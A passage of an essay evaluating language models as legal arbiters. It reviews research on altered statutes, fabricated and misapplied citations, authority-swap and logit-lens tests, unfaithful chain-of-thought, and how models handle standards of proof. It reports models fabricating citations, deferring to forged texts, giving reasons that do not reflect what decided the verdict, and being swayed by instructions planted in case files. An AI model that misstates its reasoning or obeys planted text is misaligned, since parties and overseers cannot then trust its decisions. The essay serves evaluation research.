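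Neither study used legal disputes. The closest test on legal material, in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026), used only 100 questions about contract clauses. Three copies of GPT-5-mini debating each other were less accurate than one copy working alone, reaching 80.6 percent at best compared with 83.4 percent.

### Misleading legal texts

An argument carries more weight when it cites a statute. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the statute is wrong. The paper extends the term "sycophancy", which usually means telling people what they want to hear, to include excessive trust in cited authority.

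A model wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of EU legislation affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Seven models answered each question without any legal text, with the true texts, and with versions altered to support a wrong answer. The prompt included a warning to "remain alert to details that may be incomplete or misleading". Random guessing would get 25 percent right. The last column shows accuracy on medical questions with background text altered in a similar way.

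| Model | No text | True texts | Altered texts | Altered medical texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 18.8% |

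These figures set a minimum for both rates of change. Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong on 29.5 percent of questions without a text and on only 2.5 percent with the true one, so the true texts corrected at least 92 percent of its errors. With the altered texts, it gave wrong answers to at least 80 percent of the questions it had answered correctly without a text. Gemini followed the text it was given very closely, whether the text was true or altered.

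Llama 3.1 8B resisted the altered texts best, though it still lost at least 32 percent of its right answers. It also made the least use of the true texts, so it may have resisted the altered ones only because it makes little use of any text it is given.

The changes were subtle. In one question, a new fishing regulation of December 1983 replaced the old rules for saithe but left herring under a separate regulation. The altered version added the word "UNIFORM" to the title, inserted a clause applying the new rules to all fishing voyages, and moved the herring provisions elsewhere. A model reading it would reasonably conclude that the new regulation covered both fish.

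It is unclear what the test measures, because the models had no true copy to compare with the altered one, and an arbiter is supposed to apply the law as written, not as it remembers it. A human judge given a skilfully forged regulation and no access to a law library would probably make the same mistake. The result is a strong reason not to let parties supply the only copy of a statute, but weaker evidence that the models give way to authority when they have grounds to doubt it.

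Molfetta and colleagues also argue that models are more easily misled about law than about medicine. Their figures support this clearly only for the two GPT-OSS models. Four of the seven models scored lower on the altered medical texts than on the altered legal ones. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers limited how much the reasoning models could think before answering.

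A party can also assert authority without producing any text. A test of this has to separate the reason from the pressure. In the card dispute, a tester could take an arbiter that has correctly ordered a refund and continue the case in two ways, 20 times each. In one, the tester asks the arbiter to confirm its decision. In the other, the bank adds that its general counsel, a former appeal judge, is certain that the cardholder has to prove where she kept her PIN. If the arbiter switches to the bank's side in one run after the neutral request and in nine after the lawyer's assertion, it is yielding to the lawyer's rank.

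The tester would then write a wrong decision in the bank's favor into the transcript and let the cardholder quote clause 9. An arbiter that ignores the bank's lawyer should still respond to the cardholder, because she has given it a reason it can check.

### Feedback in the AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator takes feedback from the parties early in its procedure. Each party confirms the system's summary of its claims, and the parties can comment on the system's summary of the case. They don't see the draft award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues.

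This arrangement works well for catching a missing fact or argument. If the system's summary left out the cardholder's denial that she kept the PIN with the card, she could say so before anyone relied on the summary. The arrangement also addresses a weakness of the simulated civil court, where a summary could omit a party's answer without anyone noticing.

The parties can't correct a mistake that first appears in the draft. Suppose the summary is accurate but the draft wrongly puts the burden of proof on the cardholder. She would recognize the error at once, but she would see it only if it were still in the final award. She would then have to challenge the award in court, and courts rarely reopen an arbitrator's reading of a contract.

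One argument for keeping the draft private is that only the losing party has reason to attack it, so most of the pressure on a correct draft would be towards error. An institution could reduce that problem by letting each side answer the other's comments, which would make the exchange more like a debate than one-sided lobbying. The two rates measure whether the gain in corrected errors would outweigh the right answers lost, and an institution could test this on old cases before changing its rules.

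One law firm reported that the AI Arbitrator had produced no award as of March 2026. No later count or independent accuracy figures seem to be public. Its safety in practice therefore depends largely on the human arbitrator.

### Whether human reviewers catch errors in drafts

A human reviewer also has two rates of change, the share of wrong drafts corrected and the share of right drafts made wrong. If 90 of 100 draft awards are right, and a reviewer corrects six of the ten wrong ones but spoils six of the right ones, accuracy stays at 90 percent, the same as if the reviewer had signed every draft unchanged.

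No study seems to have measured these rates for arbitrators reading machine-written awards. The closest evidence is the part of Carro and colleagues' experiment in which 80 people could question a single copy of Opus 4.5 as it argued for one statement, true or false. A draft award similarly gives the reader a fluent case for one outcome.

These people abandoned 18 of their 41 right answers and corrected 16 of their 39 wrong ones. Both rates are a little over 40 percent, as one would expect if people often followed the speaker whichever side it took. Their accuracy fell from 51 to 49 percent while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, the largest rise among the groups who judged alone. An arbitrator who became that much more confident about a draft without judging it any better would be a poor safeguard.

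Arbitrators should do better than this because they are professionals, they have the case file, and a competent system's drafts will be wrong far less often than a speaker who is assigned the false side half the time. But rare errors are easy to miss because reviewers get used to finding none. The invented citation in *FJL v TGO*, whatever its origin, reached a signed South African ruling. Arbitrators might also be less watchful if they know that the parties have confirmed the summary, just as participants in the experiment on everyday decisions were less watchful when an assistant asked them questions.

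Seeing both sides argued appears to help people more than discussion does. People who read both sides abandoned right answers about a quarter as often as those who heard from only one speaker. Discussing the question afterwards with other people left accuracy unchanged at about 63 percent but raised confidence by 5 points. Discussing it with two models raised accuracy from 54 to 57 percent, which may be due to chance.

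An institution could give its arbitrators a critique with each draft award, written by a separate model that is free to agree with the draft. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invented problems. The arbitrator would have to check each criticism against the file, because acting on a false one could lead to a bad award even when the draft was good.

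Institutions could also test their reviewers with practice cases, planting errors in some drafts, such as a reversed burden of proof or a clause that isn't in the contract, and leaving the others sound. Each arbitrator would note a provisional outcome before opening the draft. Comparing that note with the final decision would show how often arbitrators abandoned a right answer after reading a flawed draft, and how often they corrected a mistake after reading a sound one.

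## Whether the verdict depends on the authority it cites

An arbitrator can check the contract to see whether a clause cited in a draft exists. Other faulty citations are harder to find. An arbiter in the card dispute might cite clause 9 for a rule that the clause doesn't contain, which a careful reader would catch. It might also state the rule correctly but order a refund that it would have ordered whatever the clause said, and only an experiment can show this.

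An arbiter can fail on any one of these points and pass on the others. If it correctly applies clause 9 but cites "clause 19", the citation is wrong but the decision is sound. An arbiter whose citations are always accurate but don't affect its decisions is a greater risk to the parties.

### Citations that do not exist

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. They also gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked the roughly 8,000 case citations the models produced. Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25 percent of their citations. The GPT-4o releases of mid-2024 invented as few as 1.23 percent, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57 percent.

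The best models of late 2026 do much better, at least on statutes. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) asked 33 models questions drawn from the decisions of three Thai courts and looked up every section of Thai law that the models cited from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and Claude Fable 5.2 cited 4,940, and only one of these did not exist. Claude Opus 5.5 invented 0.2 percent of the sections it cited, and the open model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53 percent.

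Real Thai statutes are easier to cite by guessing than real American cases, because a guessed section number in a long code will often belong to a real section, whereas a guessed case name and page reference will almost never match a real case. A section can also be real but irrelevant to the case. When the thirteen proprietary models could search the law, they all cited more sections than the court had, and only 36 to 61 percent of the sections they cited were among those the court relied on. A verdict can hardly depend on every section cited in this way.

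Software can help with the checking, but it raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues built a test set mostly by planting errors in real legal briefs. GPT-5, with tools for searching legal databases, found 84.4 percent of the errors. Its F1 score of 0.55 implies that only about 41 percent of the citations it flagged were faulty. An arbitrator who gets that many false alarms may stop checking the flagged citations.

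### Citations that do not support the claim

In one filing that Liu and colleagues describe, a lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for the rule that a plaintiff must show exactly what the defamatory words were. The case is real, but the decision doesn't discuss that point. Someone had to read the decision to find the error, because confirming that the case exists would not have exposed it.

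Liu and colleagues checked 300 answers that older models gave in earlier research when asked to state the main holding of a case, and could confirm only 42 as correct. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) introduces a test of the same skill, in which a model has to tell supported claims from unsupported ones. The test is built from recent decisions of New York's highest court.

A model can also cite the current version of a law when an earlier version governs the case. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 Thai decisions and found that 50.7 percent cite law that has since been amended or repealed. In 2014, for example, the Thai Supreme Court refused a woman's claim to her dead sister's old-age payment because the Social Security Act did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model that read the current text awarded her the money, citing the same section as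 the court.

Models may also rely on outdated law they have learned. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 20 questions about settled Indian contract doctrine but only 7 of 10 about a 2018 reform and related developments. The wrong answers tended to state the law as it stood before the reform. Ten questions is a small sample, but two other systems also did worst on this set, scoring 6 and 5 out of 10.

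### Swapping the authority

An arbiter whose citations pass both checks may still have reached its verdict without relying on them. *Cited but Not Consulted*, from October 2026, tests for this in seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each model had to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on and give a verdict. The researchers then changed the authority while keeping the facts the same.

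Suppose that prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without his consent. A researcher asks a model whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. In a separate prompt, the researcher gives the same facts but asks about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should probably find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3. If it finds a violation of both, it may have based its verdicts on the facts alone, regardless of which article the prompt named.

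The researchers used similar swaps on two other datasets. The model had to classify US Supreme Court opinions by whether the case belonged to a given area of law, and non-disclosure agreements by whether the contract contained a given obligation.

In the fourth dataset, CaseHOLD, the model reads an excerpt from a US decision that cites a precedent, and picks the precedent's holding from five options. The researchers replaced the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" and changed nothing else.

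| Dataset | Change | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Article 8 to Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% |
| US Supreme Court | Criminal procedure to economic activity | 30.0–76.7% |
| Non-disclosure agreements | Notice of compelled disclosure to no solicitation | 43.3–50.0% |
| CaseHOLD | Precedent's name to "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7 to 100 percent of their answers. They had instructions to name one, so these rates don't measure how often they would do so unprompted. *Cited but Not Consulted* concludes that naming an authority is poor evidence that the verdict depends on it.

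Most of the percentages come from 30 cases per model, so they are rough. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict in 58.6 percent of the human rights cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 41 to 76 percent. For Qwen3 14B the figure was 31.0 percent, with an interval of 14 to 48 percent. Only two of the fifteen comparisons between pairs of models on these cases were statistically significant, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

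Qwen3 8B kept all 18 of its usable answers on CaseHOLD when the precedent's name changed, but the published interval for its rate of changed answers, 0 to 0, is misleadingly narrow. It comes from repeatedly resampling the observed results, and resampling 18 zeros always gives zero. By the reasoning used earlier for GPT-5's perfect score, the true rate could be as high as 15 percent.

Size alone didn't determine how often a model changed its verdict. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, did so in 76.7 percent of the Supreme Court cases, more than any other model, but in only 40.0 percent of the human rights cases.

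### When an unchanged verdict is correct

The rates in the table are hard to interpret because we shouldn't expect them to reach 100 percent. A model should find no violation of either article if prison staff had read nothing and treated the detainee well, and it might rightly find violations of both if guards had beaten a detainee and confiscated his family's letters.

The correct answers to the two questions differed for only 12 of the 30 non-disclosure agreements, so a model that answered every question correctly would have changed its verdict 40 percent of the time. The models changed theirs slightly more often. Qwen3 8B changed its answer on 8 of the 12 agreements where it should have and on 5 of the 18 where it shouldn't have, so its overall rate of 43.3 percent was close to the correct rate despite both kinds of error.

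*Cited but Not Consulted* therefore also reports results for cases in which the two correct answers differ, so a model has to change its verdict to be right both times. In these cases, the rate rose to between 50.0 and 66.7 percent for the non-disclosure agreements. It was 21.4 to 53.3 percent for the human rights cases and 33.3 to 66.7 percent for the Supreme Court cases.

Even those figures don't isolate indifference to the authority, because a model that reads every authority carefully can still make mistakes. Suppose it answers each question correctly with probability *a*, independently of the other. When the correct answers differ, its verdict changes if it gets both questions right or both wrong, which happens with probability

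*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

A careful model with 80 percent accuracy would change its verdict only 68 percent of the time. The same calculation with each model's published accuracy gives a rough benchmark for how often its verdict would change if ordinary error were its only fault.

| Model | Human rights: expected | Human rights: observed | Supreme Court: expected | Supreme Court: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
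| Qwen3 8B | 80% | 48% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen3 14B | 72% | 52% | 61% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 53% | 87% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50% | 21% | 61% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56% | 43% | 72% | 67% |

All ten observed rates fall below the benchmark, several by a wide margin. On the non-disclosure agreements, the same calculation predicts 51 to 64 percent, and each of the six models tested came within 6 points of the rate predicted for it. Ordinary error can therefore explain the contract results, but probably not the results from the two courts. The benchmark assumes a model is equally accurate on both questions, and the published figures cover only one of them. If Article 3 is harder for these models than Article 8, the gap would shrink.

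The low rates on CaseHOLD are the weakest evidence. The excerpt still describes the precedent after the name is removed, and the correct holding is still among the options, so a law student could often pick it out without the name. A model that keeps its answer is arguably correct to do so. The researchers accept that the name may be redundant. A stronger test would replace the precedent with one that had held the opposite.

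A change in wording can also change a verdict. To measure this, the researchers ran a paraphrase test on the human rights question. The five models changed 13.8 to 23.3 percent of their verdicts when the wording changed, compared with 31.0 to 58.6 percent when the article changed. Every model changed more verdicts in response to a new article than to new wording, so the authority apparently had some influence.

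Another control replaced the article with a placeholder that has no legal standing. Two of the five models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, changed their verdicts more often for the placeholder than for Article 3. These changes may be reasonable rather than a troubling sign of general instability, which is what *Cited but Not Consulted* uses the placeholder to measure. Nobody can violate a provision that doesn't exist, so a sensible model might reverse every finding of a violation. Half of the sampled cases involved a real violation of Article 8, so a perfect model that reasoned this way would change its verdict half the time, close to Qwen3 14B's rate of 51.7 percent.

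Asking about Article 3 instead of Article 8 changes the question as well as the authority, and this remains the central difficulty. A model could keep its verdict because it generally tends to find violations, or change it only because the question is new. *Cited but Not Consulted* describes this problem as unresolved. Instructions planted in the case file also influenced the models' verdicts.

### Reading a model's leaning after each sentence

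A second part of the study looks at when a model makes up its mind. A model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and converts that state into a probability for each possible next token. Researchers who run an open model can do the conversion early, at the end of any sentence, and see how strongly the model leans towards "yes" or "no" before it announces a verdict. The technique is called the logit lens:

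*Pₜ* = softmax(*W* · LN(*hₜ*))

Here *hₜ* is the hidden state after sentence *t*, LN rescales it, *W* turns it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the human rights cases, where the verdict takes several tokens, the researchers instead counted words suggesting "violation" or "no violation" among the 200 most likely next tokens, and corrected for how common each kind of word was.

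A sentence gets a label only if the leading answer's score is above zero and at least 1.5 times the runner-up's. Otherwise its label is blank. The *commitment step* is the earliest sentence where its own label and all later ones match the final label. If the final label is blank, there is no commitment step.

Suppose an arbiter writes six sentences about the card dispute, where "yes" means that the bank must pay.

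| Sentence | Yes | No | Ratio | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clause 9 governs this claim. | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | Blank |
| 2. The thief entered the correct PIN. | 0.15 | 0.45 | 3.0 | No |
| 3. The bank suspects that the PIN was with the card. | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1.4 | Blank |
| 4. Nobody has found the wallet. | 0.42 | 0.21 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 5. Clause 9 requires the bank to prove its suspicion. | 0.48 | 0.30 | 1.6 | Yes |
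| 6. The bank must pay the refund. | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.0 | Yes |

The last label is "yes", and so are the labels for sentences 4 and 5, but sentence 3 is blank, so the commitment step is sentence 4. The arbiter explains the burden of proof in sentence 5, but this order doesn't show that the explanation is an afterthought, because clause 9 was in the prompt from the start and could have shaped the leaning before the arbiter wrote about it. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the "yes" score after sentence 5 had been 0.44 instead of 0.48, the ratio would have been below 1.5 and the commitment step would have moved to sentence 6.

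In the experiments, no model committed to a verdict before it first named the authority, but the design made this result almost inevitable. The models usually restated the authority in their opening sentence, as instructed, and the first reading was taken at the end of that sentence. A model that had settled on its verdict before writing anything would have produced the same result.

The researchers also recorded whether the model named the authority again at or after the commitment step, but this was a poor guide to whether the verdict depended on that authority. On the Supreme Court cases, Qwen3 14B named the authority again every time but changed its verdict in only 30.0 percent of swaps. Llama 3.3 70B named it again 10 percent of the time and changed its verdict in 76.7 percent of swaps.

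### Changing the text and keeping the question

A cleaner experiment changes the text of a section of law but keeps the facts, the question and the section number the same. Akarajaradwong and colleagues did this with real amendments. They gave thirteen open models 1,670 questions from Thai court decisions, along with either the law in force on the day of the decision or the current law. Three other models graded each answer out of 10 using the Thai bar exam's marking scheme.

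Some amendments changed only the wording. For example, a 1976 provision divided marital property equally between "the man and the woman", and the 2025 version divides it between the spouses. On 331 questions about such amendments, the models' average score did not change, even when the rewording was extensive. On 428 questions where an amendment had changed the rule itself, reading the current text lowered scores by 0.45 points. The models were therefore using the text they were given, and were largely unaffected by changes that made no legal difference.

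The models cited much the same sections either way. On questions where the rule had changed, their score for citing the court's sections fell by only 0.04 out of 1. A checker who compared only section numbers would have missed nearly all the damage.

The verdicts themselves moved surprisingly little, as the share that agreed with the court shows.

| The cited law has since been | Agreed, current text | Agreed, text in force |
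|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| Amended | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| Repealed | 53.9% | 58.4% |

Giving the models the right version of an amended law raised agreement by 1.6 percentage points. If amendments that changed only the wording contributed nothing, the gain on questions where the rule changed was about 3 points. That is small for a change in the governing rule, which fits the suspicion that many verdicts depend mainly on the facts. But the gain could also be small because many amendments wouldn't change the outcome of a particular dispute, and because verdicts that changed in opposite directions would cancel out. Cases like the dead woman's old-age payment, where the two versions of the law require opposite answers, would settle whether the verdicts depend on the law, but the published averages don't separate them from the rest.

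*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests how five models for predicting judgments respond to 31 kinds of change to statutes. It reports significant limitations in their responses and finds that a model's architecture makes a large difference.

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Molfetta and colleagues that models given altered EU legislation usually followed it and answered wrongly. The tasks probably explain the difference. Molfetta and colleagues asked how one legal text affected another, so the models had only the texts to go on. The Thai questions included a story about a marriage or a bankruptcy, and a model can guess an outcome from a story without using the law. An arbiter is nearly always given such a story too.

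### Whether the stated reasons do any work

An arbiter also cites facts in its reasons, and an observer can test those in the same way. *Cited but Not Consulted* summarises *FACET*, a 2026 working paper by Venkateshwar Reddy Jambula. *FACET* changes facts in US tort cases, which are claims for injury or other harm, and checks whether the importance a model attributes to each factor changes accordingly. The attributions changed for moderately standard factors but not for the most standard ones.

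One plausible explanation is that models repeat the factors that legal writing usually lists. Writing about negligence, for example, nearly always discusses whether the defendant took reasonable care, so a model may call that factor decisive even in a case that depends on something else. If so, the most conventional parts of a judgment would be the least informative about how the model reached it.

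*Walk the Talk?* (2025) turns this comparison into a general method. One model identifies the main concepts in a question and writes realistic versions with each concept changed. The researchers then compare the concepts that shift the answer with those that the explanation presents as influential. The comparison would show a mismatch if an arbiter attributed its verdict to the cardholder's late call when the photograph of her PIN had changed it.

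Other experiments edit the written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 leading models, on tasks such as school mathematics and judging whether a review is positive. For most models, the answer rarely depended on any single sentence. OpenAI's o4-mini was an exception. On five of six tasks, removing a sentence changed its answer 74 to 88 percent of the time, and no more than 2 percent of sentences were enough on their own to recover the answer.

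On the sixth task, medical exam questions, only 24 percent of o4-mini's sentences were necessary. Answering these questions depends heavily on recalling professional knowledge, as answering legal questions often does. The figure for law might therefore be closer to 24 percent than to 80, though nobody seems to have measured it.

Deleting sentences can also make good reasons look useless. If an award rests on two independent grounds, each sufficient to decide the case, removing either one leaves the verdict unchanged, even though both are sound and a lawyer would want to see both. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues, from experiments that insert errors into a model's reasoning and observe what follows, that the difficulty of the case also matters. A model that can answer an easy question immediately does not need the steps it writes down.

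Much of the evidence that models' written reasoning is unfaithful comes from planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites research in which reasoning models mentioned the hints less than 20 percent of the time. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses an incomplete explanation with a false one. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Allowing more computation also made models much more likely to mention the hint.

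The objection is a fair criticism of the test, but a losing party can't contest a deciding factor that the reasons omit, even if every sentence in them is true.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) suggests the more practical standard of whether a reader of the reasoning could predict what the model would do if the case changed. It reports many instances in which the reasoning contained nothing false but gave no basis for such a prediction. It also cites research in which leading models answered "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" The standard suits law because people read judgments partly to learn how later cases will be decided. If an arbiter writes that the bank lost for lack of proof, a reader would predict that the photograph of the PIN would reverse the result, and an observer can test that prediction.

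### Tests on larger models

No published study seems to have repeated the authority swap of *Cited but Not Consulted* on the most capable models. Outsiders can't use the logit lens on these models because the developers don't let them read the hidden states, but anyone with access to a model can run the swap by changing the law in the prompt.

Posner and Saran's road accident case in effect tested whether the verdict depends on the authority, because moving the court to another state changed the governing rule but not the accident or the question. In this dispute, the decisions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro depended on the authority, while GPT-4.1 failed the test. The federal judges also often departed from the governing law, so a weak link between authority and verdict is not unique to language models.

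But that was one easy dispute, and a model that has learned enough law can often reach the right verdict without consulting the text it cites. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of 10 on the Thai questions from memory and 7.78 when it could search the law in force. To find out whether a model uses the text, a tester needs an authority that differs from anything the model could have learned.

A test based on the card dispute could ask the model whether the bank must refund the €640, using the same facts each time but four different versions of the clause.

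| Clause in the record | Correct verdict | Refunds in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original clause 9 | Refund | 20 |
| The same rule in other words | Refund | 20 |
| The original text, numbered clause 14 | Refund | 19 |
| Cardholder must prove where she kept the PIN | No refund | 12 |

In these invented results, the arbiter passes the first three tests and fails the last, ordering a refund in 12 of 20 runs although the clause now requires the opposite. The tester should read the reasons the model gave in those 12 runs. If the model wrote that the clause puts the burden on the bank, it has misread the clause or substituted a rule it remembers from real consumer contracts, and asking it to quote the clause before deciding might help. If it stated the new burden correctly, quoting the clause won't help, because the model ordered the refund despite having read the clause correctly.

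## Conflicting evidence and the burden of proof

Clause 9 is easy to apply when nobody has evidence about the PIN, but most hearings are more complicated. Suppose the police catch the thief, who says the PIN was on a slip of paper in the wallet. The cardholder's sister says the cardholder always memorises her PINs. The bank still has the burden of proof, but the arbiter must now decide how much weight to give each statement.

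### From evidence to verdict

The arbiter weighs the evidence and estimates how likely the disputed fact is. It then compares that likelihood with the standard of proof, the level of certainty the law requires. If the evidence falls short, the party with the burden of proof loses. In common-law countries, the usual civil standard is that the fact must be more likely than not. An arbiter who finds the thief and the sister equally believable should therefore order the refund, and doesn't have to decide which of them is telling the truth.

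Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a short calculation shows why their standard is higher. Let *p* be the probability that the defendant is guilty, and suppose a wrongful conviction is *k* times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Convicting then has an expected harm of *k*(1 − *p*) and acquitting has an expected harm of *p*, so convicting does less harm only when

*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

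In a dispute over €640, a mistake costs either party the same amount, so *k* is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) quotes the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Setting *k* to 10 gives a threshold of about 91 percent.

*Legal Standards by the Numbers* reports a survey of 124 judges, who on average put the civil standard at 54.4 percent and reasonable doubt at 90.1 percent. The standard deviation for reasonable doubt was 7 points, so some judges would convict on noticeably weaker evidence than others. Some judges reject such figures altogether, and the article quotes a dissenting judge who called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold".

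A single estimate of probability can lead to opposite verdicts under the two standards. Suppose six people, including the cardholder's neighbour, are equally likely to have taken her card, so the odds that he did are 1 to 5. Footage from the electronics shop shows a buyer who looks like him. Such footage is 20 times as likely if he was the buyer, which raises the odds to 4 to 1. A friend of the neighbour then says they spent the evening together. Friends sometimes give false alibis, so his statement lowers the odds by only a quarter, to 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75 percent.

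If the bank sues the neighbour for the €640, it should win, because 75 percent is more than 50. If a prosecutor charges him with theft on the same evidence, the court should acquit him, because 75 percent is well short of 90.

### Whether models apply the standard

Telling people which standard to use does not always change their verdicts. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a 1990 review, reports that plaintiffs won less often under stricter standards when the instructions expressed them as probabilities. Verbal definitions alone did not have the intended effect.

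Nobody seems to have published this experiment on language models. An observer could run it on the neighbour's case by preparing files with increasingly strong evidence and giving each one to a model 20 times under each standard of proof. The results might look like this invented example.

| Evidence against the neighbour | Civil: bank wins | Criminal: guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Footage too blurred to identify anyone | 0 | 0 |
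| Clear footage, but a friend gives an alibi | 18 | 16 |
| Clear footage, and the goods are in his flat | 20 | 20 |

This arbiter decides the weakest and strongest files correctly. On the middle file, it should usually find for the bank in the civil court and acquit in the criminal court, but it convicts in 16 runs. It is applying roughly the same threshold in both courts, which a tester who used only clear cases would miss. The observer could then state the standard as a percentage to see whether that helps a model as it helped people.

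The closest published tests remove evidence from a case file. *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests two small models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, on four versions of each of 200 Chinese criminal cases. One version keeps all the facts, another leaves out inessential details, a third leaves out decisive support for the charge, and the last contains only the accusation. The models should have found the charge established only in the first two versions. Across the other two, Qwen3-8B still found it established 63 percent of the time, and GLM-4-9B 84 percent.

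Ordinary training did not solve the problem. The researchers trained each model on pairs of cases that differed in one decisive condition, and the trained models were almost perfect on new pairs of the same kind. But on the 200 cases, the trained models judged about 97 percent of the unsupported charges to be established, probably because they had learned to recognise features of the training pairs. A more targeted edit to the models lowered the rate to about 49 percent, but the edited models rejected 14 and 8 percent of the supported charges.

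Wang and colleagues note that their test doesn't measure credibility or a court's standard of proof. The test is less demanding, because an accusation without supporting evidence fails any standard.

Jeong and Lee tested somewhat stronger models on real South Korean acquittals. With a prompt that divided the legal analysis into three stages, GPT-4.1 mini found 60 percent of the acquitted defendants guilty, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 77 percent guilty. Jeong and Lee attribute these verdicts to descriptions of the facts that follow the prosecution's account. Such descriptions also weaken the test, because they may omit the evidence that led the court to acquit.

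They then had the same model also play a defence lawyer who challenged the judge at each stage. Gemini's rate of wrongful convictions fell to 62 percent, but GPT-4.1 mini's fell only to 58 percent. The effect was much larger on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, whose rate of wrongful convictions fell from 84 to 17 percent, while the share of guilty defendants it acquitted rose from 10 to 31 percent.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the standard of proof. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the change does more good than harm when more than about 3 percent of defendants are innocent. If the two errors are equally bad, that figure rises to about 24 percent. Adding a defence lawyer is also an unreliable way to set the threshold, since with Llama 3.1 8B it raised wrongful convictions from 37 to 46 percent.

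Some models can at least discuss reasonable doubt sensibly. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* describes a robbery case in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok acted as jurors. ChatGPT first leaned towards conviction because the victim had identified the defendant immediately and consistently. After discussion, it joined the others in acquitting because the record was ambiguous about whether he had shared the robber's intent or helped with the robbery. One trial can't show whether the models would have ruled differently under a civil standard.

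Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher who took part in the discussion reported by UNC School of Law, objects that applying a standard such as reasonable doubt requires a system that represents the world, and that it is unclear whether language models do. Researchers can test a model without settling that question. If its verdicts don't change appropriately when the standard of proof does, it is unfit to apply one, whatever it represents. Even if they do, Kotzen's objection still bears on whether to trust the model in cases unlike those tested.

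### Picking a side when the evidence conflicts

Before applying any standard, an arbiter has to recognise that the evidence conflicts. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested whether language models do this in fact-checking, not legal disputes. Models read a claim and the evidence annotators had collected about it, then chose whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient.

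The dataset labelled 150 of the 285 claims in the main test as conflicting. One was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96 percent.

The prompt strongly favoured the answer "conflicting". It listed four situations that called for that answer, included an instruction not to reduce such cases to "refutes", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". Four newer models still picked a side on 21 to 48 percent of the conflicting claims. With a neutral prompt that only named and briefly explained the four answers, they picked a side on about 60 percent of them.

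In a stricter test, each model first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave its verdict with the list still available. The table shows how often the models picked a side on claims with conflicting evidence. Its last column counts the verdicts in which the model had listed evidence for the other side.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Main prompt | Main prompt, after listing | Had listed opposing evidence |
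|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63% | 29% | 18% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% | 30% | 22% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63% | 48% | 39% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59% | 21% | 25% | 13 of 37 |

GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had usually listed the opposing evidence before they ruled against it, so overlooking it can't explain most of their one-sided verdicts. Their lists included a median of two opposing items.

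Making a list reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four models. But GPT-5.6 Terra also answered "conflicting" on 20 percent of the claims with one-sided evidence, up from 9 percent. Part of its improvement therefore came from giving that answer more often in general.

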